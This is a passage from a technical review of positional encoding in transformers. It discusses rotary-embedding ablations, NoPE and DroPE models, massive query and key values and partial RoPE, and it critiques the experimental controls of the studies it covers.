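**Effect on classification.** Activations can have similar spatial structure and still differ from the originals. To show whether the models can still recognize objects, the table gives the share of 5,000 photographs that each model classified correctly. In the shuffled rows, Mannes and colleagues kept the rotations on but gave each patch the rotation for another patch's position.

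| | naver ViT-B | reg1-gap ViT-B | naver ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Blocks 0–5 without rotation | 70.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Blocks 0–5 shuffled | 67.2% | 57.4% | 53.4% |
| No rotation in any block | 38.8% | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| All blocks shuffled (mean of two shuffles) | 33.8% | 22.7% | 20.8% |

Keeping the rotations in the last six blocks preserves about 69% of the accuracy that naver ViT-B loses when all its rotations are off. The figures for the other two models are 49% and 43%.

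The shuffled rows test whether models fail without rotation because they were never trained without it. Each patch still gets a rotation that occurred in training, and each query is still compared with keys at many offsets. Shuffling nevertheless lowers accuracy about as much as removal does. Mannes and colleagues conclude that the models lose accuracy because they lack positional information, not because the edited rotations differ from those used in training.

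This is good evidence, but not quite proof. Shuffling the rotations removes the true positions and also supplies false ones. In these models, shuffling the rotations in every block has exactly the same effect on the prediction as shuffling the patches of the photograph, because nothing else in the network depends on their order. We are therefore comparing a model with no rotation to a model given a scrambled picture. Both lack the true layout, but each also has a further problem, and those two problems could happen to harm the predictions by about the same amount.

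After restoring the rotations from block 6 onward, Mannes and colleagues kept them off in one head at a time. A "head" here means the heads with the same number in each of the last six blocks. These share no weights, so the grouping is somewhat arbitrary. Most of the heads that contributed most to rebuilding position information restored mainly one axis. In naver ViT-B, keeping the rotations off in head 6 lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1.

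The same head had the largest effect on accuracy. Turning off its late rotations in the intact model lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and turning off blocks 0 to 5 lowers it by 14.1. Doing both lowers it by 18.4 points, 3.8 more than the sum of the separate drops. The head looks almost irrelevant in the intact model because the early blocks have already supplied what it would provide.

Turning off all the rotations in a hybrid model with both APE and RoPE reduced its accuracy on photographs from 80.5% to 37.4%. Yet a probe identified each patch's exact place slightly more often than in the intact model, 88.6% against 85.1%. The position information was still present, but the attention heads apparently needed the rotations to use it. The paper reports no shuffled control for this model, so some of the loss in accuracy could come from unfamiliar attention scores.

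### Why the sparse autoencoder was a poor tool here

Mannes and colleagues used a different method on the APE models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, found about 20 features in each model that responded to particular rows or columns, and set those features to zero. They tried the same method on the RoPE models but abandoned it.

Replacing naver ViT-B's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without removing any features, raised the spatial-structure score by up to 0.214. The intact model's score at block 4 is 0.469. An edit that shifts the score this much by itself can't reliably show the effect of removing a few features. In two APE models, the same replacement changed the score by only about 0.06. In DINOv3, zeroing 22 features lowered the score only from 0.948 to 0.863, far short of the 30% drop that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum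 for a usable edit.

The reconstruction error could be added back, as it was for the APE models, so that only the chosen features change, but the RoPE models had no clear position features to choose. In the APE models, the selected features were on average 5 to 10 times as active in their strongest row or column as over the whole grid. For the most selective feature in the RoPE models, the ratio was 3.4.

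Replacing a rotation with the identity introduces no reconstruction error, and the researcher can undo it exactly. However, it may still produce unnatural states in later layers.

### Every layer of a language model

Removing all the rotations has a different effect in a causal language model than in π0.5 or a vision transformer. The causal mask still provides position information, as the algebra showed, so symmetry no longer guarantees that this information disappears, and it may even become more prominent.

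Ruscio and colleagues used this kind of removal to study absolute position in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They took 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and sampled 4,000 pairs of query and key for each head. They then fitted two regressions to the attention between the pairs. The first predicts it from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. The second also uses the positions of the query and key. R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains, and the measure of leakage is the gain from the second regression:

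ΔR² = R²(offset and positions) − R²(offset alone).

If attention depended only on content and offset, and content were unrelated to position, ΔR² would be close to zero. The table gives the average ΔR² over all heads. In the scrambled version, the rotations are still applied, but a random permutation assigns their frequencies to the wrong coordinates.

| Model | Intact | No rotation in any layer | Scrambled rotation |
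|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 (2.88×) | 0.0388 (2.71×) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 (3.24×) | 0.0370 (2.42×) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0391 (2.14×) | 0.0386 (2.12×) |

Even the highest of these values is only about 5% of the variance, but the increases are large and occur in all three models.

Ruscio and colleagues take these results to mean that the residual stream contains absolute position, that this position reaches the queries and keys, and that the rotation normally obscures it. Without the rotation, they write, it becomes "directly readable from the unrotated queries and keys." On this view, the leakage is present in the vectors even when the rotation is applied.

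But at layer 20, these queries and keys differ from the intact model's because they come from a stream that twenty layers have built without rotation, and those layers may have added position that the intact model doesn't have. One reason to expect this is that a head that relied on its rotation to pick out nearby tokens now spreads its attention more evenly over the preceding tokens. As described earlier, evenly spread attention leaves traces of absolute position in the output. Removing the rotation in every layer could therefore write more absolute position into the stream, and ΔR² would rise even if the rotation had never hidden anything.

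The scrambled result fits this rival reading at least as well. If the scrambling treats queries and keys alike and keeps each plane's two coordinates together, the model still rotates every vector, and its scores still depend on position only through the offset. Leakage rises almost as much as it does with no rotation, even though there are no unrotated queries and keys to read from. Scrambling and removing the rotation would then be alike only in that both break the match between the rotation and the trained weights. But Ruscio and colleagues write that their scrambling destroys the relative-offset property. That would be true if it gave a plane's two coordinates different frequencies, and absolute position could then affect the scores directly. In that case the scrambled result wouldn't favor either reading.

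### Scores or weights

It also matters whether the regressions used attention scores or attention weights. The paper's definition uses scores, and its limitations section refers to leakage in "attention logits", which is another name for scores. But the paper also attributes part of the leakage to the softmax denominator, which affects only the weights. A regression on scores can't detect the effect of the same layer's denominator and could detect only the mask's indirect effect through earlier layers.

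The first layer can be used to check this because its queries and keys come straight from the token embeddings, so its scores for a given pair are the same with or without the causal mask. If the regressions had used scores, removing the mask should not have changed the first layer's leakage. Ruscio and colleagues report that leakage fell to about half in Mistral's first layer, to between 50% and 70% in every layer of Llama, and to between 15% and 30% in every layer of Qwen. This suggests that the regressions used weights, or something else computed after softmax.

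Those figures call for some caution because they don't match the paper's overall results. The paper reports that removing the mask left 35% of the leakage across all of Llama's heads together. That can't be the average if every layer kept at least 50%, so the two results probably come from different calculations.

If the regressions did use attention weights, the increase has a third possible explanation, which doesn't require the queries or keys to contain positional information. Evenly spread weights depend only on absolute position, so flattening a head's attention could raise ΔR² through the softmax denominator alone.

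Using scores would avoid this problem, but ΔR² would still be a share of the variance, so it could rise just because the total variance fell. Suppose a head's scores have a variance of 10, of which absolute position contributes 0.143, so that ΔR² is 0.0143. Removing the rotation eliminates the variance that came from offsets. If the total falls to 3.5 and absolute position still contributes 0.143, ΔR² rises to 0.041. That is about the increase in Llama, even though the scores contain no more positional information than before.

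### The missing recomputation

The offline recomputation described earlier would separate the first two readings. The researcher calculates unrotated scores from the intact model's saved queries and keys, then runs the same regression on the same pairs. This measures how much absolute position those scores contain when no layer has received an altered input. It is also useful to do the opposite, taking the pre-rotation vectors from the run without any rotation and rotating them offline. The model can be run with or without rotation, and the scores can be calculated with or without it. The published Llama results cover two of these four combinations.

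| | Rotated scores | Unrotated scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Vectors from the intact model** | 0.0143 | Not measured |
| **Vectors from the model without rotation** | Not measured | 0.0413 |

If Ruscio and colleagues are right that the rotation hides position already present in the vectors, the upper right cell should be close to 0.041. If the altered layers create the extra position, that cell should stay near 0.014. A value in between would mean both effects contribute. Zheng and colleagues used the same design on π0.5, where removing layer 12's own rotation made almost no difference at mid noise and the rotations in earlier layers accounted for nearly all of the effect.

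The regression should use scores, so that the softmax denominator can't affect the result. The researcher should report both the variance due to absolute position and its share of the total. Comparing the lower left cell with the upper left one would then show how much the altered states matter when the rotation is back in place.

The existing data may already contain part of the answer. The first layer has no layers below it, so its queries and keys are the same in both runs, and its result with the rotation off is already what an offline recomputation would give. If leakage rises as much there as in the rest of the network, altered inputs can't be the cause. If it hardly rises in the first layer and grows with depth, altered inputs probably are the cause, although the intact model's residual stream may also gain positional information with depth. The full recomputation would settle that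 too, because it measures every layer on natural inputs.

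## Models trained or retrained without positional encoding

If a model is trained without rotation, or trained further after rotation is removed, its weights can adapt, so unfamiliar states are much less of a concern. But the researcher is then comparing two models rather than two runs of one model, so a difference between their activations may come from the missing encoding or from anything else that differed in training.

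The entries of an activation vector don't correspond by number across separately trained models. In the released RoBERTa-base, entry 588 is the largest in every vector that Luo and colleagues recorded. When they trained the same design from scratch, the largest was usually entry 81, which they attributed to the different random starting weights. Subtracting one model's activations from another's, entry by entry, would be meaningless, so the comparison has to use quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as the loss or the accuracy of a probe.

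### A pair of text encoders from 2020

Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps with the same settings, except that one had no position vectors. The models learned to fill in hidden words, and the perplexity on those words was 4.3 with position vectors and 354.0 without them. Only the model with position vectors had the extreme entries described earlier, so Luo and colleagues concluded that these entries are tied directly to positional information.

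The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so without position vectors it has no information about word order. The model trained without them had a perplexity of 354, so it failed to learn most of what the model trained with them learned, and this may be why the extreme entries are missing. Haviv and colleagues saw the same failure in a larger RoBERTa, which had a perplexity of 147.18 without positional encoding and about 4 with any of three encodings.

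### Causal language models nearly keep up

With a causal mask, the result is very different. Haviv and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their positional encoding. The table lists their perplexities, which are comparable within a column but not between columns because the two datasets are tokenized differently.

| Encoding | WikiText-103, 247 million parameters | The Pile, 1.3 billion parameters |
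|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned position vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

On the Pile, a large collection of English text, the gap between NoPE and ALiBi shrank from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. The gap widened with text length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

This comparison leaves out RoPE. NoPE models perform close to models with APE but clearly worse than models with RoPE. Gelberg and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens and got a perplexity of 23.77 with NoPE and 21.72 with RoPE. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, also found a higher final loss with NoPE than with RoPE at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

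The position probes of Haviv and colleagues show that NoPE models acquire positional information. The probe's accuracy starts at chance, but it can predict position within the first four layers. By the middle of the network, it locates tokens about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. All the models lose much of this information in the last layers. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer is enough to count positions exactly, so trained models seem to learn a slower and less exact solution. The probe's estimates also become less precise later in the text, as expected if the signal is something like 1/t.

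To test whether the model uses order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11. A single NoPE attention layer can't detect such a shuffle, so the rise depends on information about order that lower layers add to the vectors.

The rise in loss on shuffled text doesn't show that the model uses the absolute position that the probe recovers, since information about which words are neighbors might be enough. The size of the rise is also suspicious. These models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 10.8. A model that relied only on how common each token is would do better. The shuffled context seems to have made predictions worse than no context would, perhaps as much because the input was unfamiliar as because the order was lost.

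### What remains of the mask's traces after training

An untrained NoPE model encodes position in the variance of its attention output, which shrinks at later positions. Chi and colleagues found that the lowest layer of a fully trained model still followed this pattern closely, while higher layers departed from it.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different trace of position, the similarity between nearby tokens' vectors. They trained small six-layer NoPE models on tasks that need position, such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, they took pairs of tokens up to it and counted how often the nearer of the two had the more similar vector. They also scored how consistently the variance is ordered by position. Both scores are about 0.5 when there is no pattern.

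| Reversal task, trained model | Similarity score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Layer 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Layer 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Layer 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Layer 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Layer 5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Layer 6 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The similarity pattern persists through training better than the variance pattern. In almost every layer, a probe also predicted tokens' positions most accurately when its only input was each token's cosine similarity to the last token.

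The causal mask hides that input from the token itself, so only the last token can make the comparison, by looking back. It could use the similarities to work out how far back each of the other tokens is, but an early token can't use them to find its own position. Zuo and colleagues think neither trace can fully explain how their models reach perfect scores.

How a NoPE model compensates may also depend on its training. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compares RoPE and NoPE models of 350 million parameters under several optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights. The paper's measure of positional processing was about three times as high without RoPE (0.125 against 0.038) in models with the optimizer Muon and the narrowest feed-forward layers, but lower without RoPE (0.013 against 0.018) in models with the more common AdamW and the widest layers. Comparing only one pair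 of models could therefore have suggested that removing RoPE raises the measure or that it lowers it.

### Why NoPE models learn more slowly

Gelberg and colleagues argue that NoPE models can represent position but are slow to learn how. They start with the constant sequence discussed earlier, on which a NoPE head spreads its attention evenly whatever its query and key matrices are. Changing those matrices doesn't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero and the NoPE head, unlike a RoPE head, can't learn to prefer any position from such a sequence.

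Gelberg and colleagues then prove a similar result for nearly identical tokens. If the vectors entering the first layer differ by at most a small amount ε, a head's preference for particular positions is at most a constant times ε in every layer, and so are the gradients that would build up such a preference. They say the start of training fits this description because the initial embeddings are random numbers close to zero.

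The theorem's condition may not hold in practice, because embeddings that are all small are not necessarily alike. Most current models normalize each vector before the first attention layer, which scales small embeddings up to ordinary size. Independent random vectors with hundreds of entries are then nearly perpendicular. The gradients measured in untrained models are better evidence. Gradients toward attending to the current or the previous token were consistently larger with RoPE than without it, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

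### DroPE: removing the rotation late in training

If the rotation matters mostly for learning, a model might be able to do without it after training. Gelberg and colleagues trained a RoPE model on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotation from every layer, and trained it on another 2 billion tokens at the original text length. They call the method DroPE, for dropping positional embeddings, and the last phase recalibration.

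The table compares models trained on about 16 billion tokens in total, with the rotation removed at different times.

| Rotation removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training (NoPE) | 23.77 |
| After 8 billion tokens | 22.42 |
| After 14 billion tokens | 21.73 |
| Never (RoPE) | 21.72 |

The model whose rotation was removed after 14 billion tokens performed as well by the end of training as the model that kept it. A model can therefore predict text equally well without rotation, and the NoPE model's poor result comes from having to learn without it.

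The RoPE model and its recalibrated version are a better pair for measuring activations than two models trained separately. Both start from the same weights at 14 billion tokens, so a head or an entry in one is more likely to have a counterpart in the other. They were also trained on the same amount of text. Besides the rotation, they differ only in learning rate. Recalibration warmed it up again to 0.001, while the RoPE model's rate had peaked at 0.0003 and was near the end of its decline.

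Gelberg and colleagues plot the recovery but give no figure for the loss immediately after they removed every rotation, before the model's weights adapted. That figure would show how much the removal alone harmed the model, and so how much the recalibration had to recover.

DroPE also works on models that others have already trained. Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotary positional encoding from SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on 600 billion tokens. With under 5 billion tokens of further training, or 0.8% of the original amount, the model recovered more than 95% of its performance on six standard tests. They also tried runs of 30, 60 and 120 billion tokens, and the model from the longest run slightly outperformed the original, with an average score of 53.4 compared with 53.1.

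The recalibrated SmolLM was trained on many billions more tokens than the original, so some of the recovery may come from the extra training alone. The figures don't include the control needed to measure this effect, a RoPE version trained on the same extra text.

The long SmolLM runs also added query-key normalization. At a learning rate of 0.001, the final loss was 2.496 with this normalization and 6.334 without it, because training became unstable. At 0.0003, it made little difference (2.555 with it, 2.530 without). DroPE therefore works without the normalization. But the normalization changes the queries and keys, so differences between these vectors and those of the original SmolLM can't be attributed to removing the rotation alone.

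DroPE is mainly meant to let models read longer texts than they were trained on. At twice the training length, the DroPE model trained from scratch found one requested number among several hidden ones in 41.6% of trials, compared with 36.2% for the NoPE model, 0% for the unmodified RoPE model, and 19.4% for the best of three methods that rescale RoPE's frequencies. For longer texts, Gelberg and colleagues had to multiply DroPE's attention scores by a factor tuned on held-out texts of the target length. This factor was 1.29 at twice the training length.

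*Reversible Foundations* (2026) applies DroPE to a model of 120 billion parameters. It recalibrates the model before the final low-learning-rate phase of training, because the weights should adapt more easily then. It describes the gain in text length as theoretical and hasn't measured it.

### Massive values

DroPE makes it possible to test a claim about what RoPE does to queries and keys. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, measured the size of every entry of a head over all the tokens in a text:

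M = √(sum of the squared entry over all tokens).

Jin and colleagues call an entry massive if its M is more than five times the average M in that head. If 127 of a head's 128 entries have size 1 and the last has size 10, the average is 1.07 and the threshold 5.35, so the last entry is massive. They found such entries in the queries and keys of several RoPE models, mostly in slow rotation planes and at similar places in different heads. They did not find the pattern in values, or in GPT-2 and OPT, which use APE. Jonasson's rotary offset features are closely related to these entries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) uses the term "massive activations" for something different, the extreme entries of the residual stream, which it traces to the normalization and feed-forward weights of one layer.

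Jin and colleagues tested what massive values do by replacing the largest entry of each query and key with an average value while the model read its prompt. The table gives accuracy before and after this change, in percent.

| Model | School mathematics | Film reviews | Facts about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
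| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Replacing small entries instead hardly changed any score. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are critical for understanding information in the prompt but much less important for recalling facts stored in the weights.

The film reviews don't support that distinction very well. The task is to say whether a review is positive or negative, so a model that understood nothing in the review could still be right about half the time by guessing. An accuracy of 1.8% means the model tested mostly failed to give a usable answer. Jin and colleagues also report that the disrupted Llama3-8B produced highly repetitive text on this task. The questions about cities need only a yes or no, and guessing hides part of the damage there. If both answers are equally common, Gemma2-9B lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

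The control is also too weak, because replacing a small entry with an average changes the vector only slightly, far less than replacing the largest entry does. Spreading a change of equal size over other entries would show whether the massive entries matter for any reason besides their size.

Jin and colleagues attribute massive values to RoPE, but the models without RoPE in their comparison, GPT-2 and OPT, also differ from current models in many other ways. Llama-2-7B and its DroPE version, which has RoPE removed, are a closer pair. Gelberg and colleagues recalibrated the DroPE version on 20 billion tokens without adding query-key normalization. The counts of massive entries below are averages over ten short texts, from a small 2026 comparison of the two models that used Jin and colleagues' threshold. Each model has 131,072 query entries and 131,072 key entries. The perplexities show the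 effect of setting the massive entries to zero.

| | Llama-2-7B | DroPE version |
|---|---|---|
| Massive entries in queries | 1,476 | 901 |
| Massive entries in keys | 1,497 | 1,332 |
| Massive entries in values | 174 | 177 |
| Perplexity, intact | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, massive entries set to zero | 1,508.5 | 22.7 |
| Perplexity, as many random entries set to zero | 1.31 | 1.49 |

Most of the massive entries survived 20 billion tokens of training without rotation, so a model doesn't need rotation to keep them, although rotation may have caused them to form. Training a NoPE model of the same design from scratch would better test where they come from.

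The DroPE version also depends less on the massive entries in its queries and keys. Setting them to zero raises the loss by 7.1 in the original and by 2.7 in the DroPE version. The percentage rise in perplexity is about 80 times as large in the original, but this exaggerates the difference because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. Part of the gap in loss may arise because the DroPE version has a quarter fewer massive entries to set to zero.

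The algebra could explain the rest. A large entry that is nearly the same in every key affects the attention weights only while it rotates, so removing the rotation could make many massive entries irrelevant even if their size never changed. Measuring how much these entries vary from token to token could test this.

Results on tasks point in the same direction. Replacing the largest entry in each head with an average cut the original model's success at finding a five-digit number hidden in filler text from 100% to 0%, while the DroPE version stayed at 60%. But the test used only 20 prompts, and the DroPE version was much worse even before the replacement. The texts for the perplexity test were also unusually easy to predict. A perplexity of 1.3 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of 77%, as it might with famous or repetitive passages.

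The main limitation is that the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a larger sample would not fix that. The DroPE version lacks the original's rotation and was trained on 20 billion more tokens. Without a RoPE version that received the same further training, nobody can say which of the two differences reduced the massive entries.

### Rotations masked after training and rotations never learned

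*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* studies rotation planes by switching them off in a finished model and by training new models without them. Its models have 380 million parameters, 32 rotation planes per head and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The planes are numbered from 0, the fastest, to 31.

The paper first recomputed attention offline to find the planes that matter. For each head and plane, it replaced that plane's part of the attention score with its unrotated version and measured how much the attention weights changed. The effect was greatest around planes 21 and 22, which take 2,650 and 3,533 tokens to make a full turn, or 1.3 and 1.7 times the training length. In a model trained on texts twice as long, the peak moved to plane 24, which takes 6,283 tokens. The planes that matter therefore seem to depend on the length of the training texts.

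The table shows the results without these rotations. Retrieval is the average score on six tasks that require the model to find an answer in a text, and commonsense is the average score on short reasoning tasks.

| Model | Retrieval | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| All planes rotate | 27.72% | 42.66% |
| Same model, planes 21 and 22 masked after training | 21.57% | 42.63% |
| Trained with only planes 0–22 rotating | 30.78% | 42.49% |
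| Trained with only planes 0–20 rotating | 30.24% | 42.63% |

Masking the two rotations shows that this trained model relies on them for retrieval. Most of the drop in the average comes from the three tasks that include texts longer than the training length, which were cropped to fit. On one of these tasks, accuracy fell from 17.60% to 2.18%. The three tasks without such texts each lost less than two points. Masking other pairs of planes also lowered the average, in one case to 23.44%, but had no comparable effect on the three tasks with long texts.

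A model trained without the rotations in planes 21 and 22 can learn to retrieve just as well as one trained with them, although the masking result alone might suggest that retrieval requires them. The last two rows differ only in these planes, and their retrieval scores are about half a point apart. Both scores are higher than that of the model in which everything rotates.

The models trained without the slow rotations were also tested on longer texts. At 4,096 tokens, the model that rotated only planes 0–20 found a hidden fact in 83% of texts, while the model that rotated all planes found it in 11%. However, results at a single length can be misleading. In tests at more closely spaced lengths, the first model found the fact in 99% of texts at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072, 80% at 3,584 and 15% at 5,120.

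### Unrotated parts of ordinary models

Many released models already leave part of each query and key unrotated. According to Khan and colleagues, RoPE rotates 25% of each query and key in GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Qwen3-Next, 40% in Phi-2, 50% in Nemotron-4-340B, and 100% in the Llama series and most Qwen models.

Models trained on 100 billion tokens reached a loss close to that of full RoPE when 10% or more of the entries in each head rotated. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama design, whose heads have 64 entries, 10% is about three rotation planes. With a single plane, the loss stayed near that of NoPE. The pattern was similar with better training data, with texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and with 8 billion parameters.

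The NoPE runs were also less stable. In the Pythia design, the loss jumped after tens of billions of tokens and never recovered, regardless of random seed. Query-key normalization prevented this, though the final loss was still higher than with RoPE. Anyone who trains a NoPE model for comparison may therefore also have to change its normalization, which adds a second difference between the models.

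In a model with partial RoPE, a researcher can record the rotated and unrotated parts of the attention score from the same run, without changing how the head was trained to compute them. Like any unrotated score, the unrotated part doesn't measure content alone. It also doesn't show what the rotated part would be without rotation.

Other models leave out the rotation in whole layers. Llama 4 Scout does this in every fourth layer. *ConvPE* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a current model, uses NoPE in its global-attention layers, which can attend to the whole text.

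*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* tests the benefits of such a design. One of its models combines NoPE attention heads, which can attend to the whole text, with recurrent heads in the same layer. The recurrent heads update a fixed-size memory token by token and favor recent tokens. A second version of the model was trained with RoPE in the attention heads.

| Global attention heads | Retrieval | Hidden fact, texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | Commonsense |
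|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 28.98% | 68.42% | 42.78% |
| RoPE | 23.67% | 22.42% | 42.64% |

The attention heads did better without rotation than with it when recurrent heads supplied order. Gelberg and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found the opposite in models that rely on attention alone. How well a head works without rotation depends on which other parts of the model supply position information.

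The NoPE layers of a mixed model are convenient for recording attention because the plain dot product is the score they use. But their inputs come from layers that encode position, and the surrounding recurrent heads or RoPE layers may perform functions that an ordinary head performs with its rotation. Measurements from these NoPE layers describe how attention without rotation works in that design, and they can't be applied to a RoPE head with its rotation switched off.
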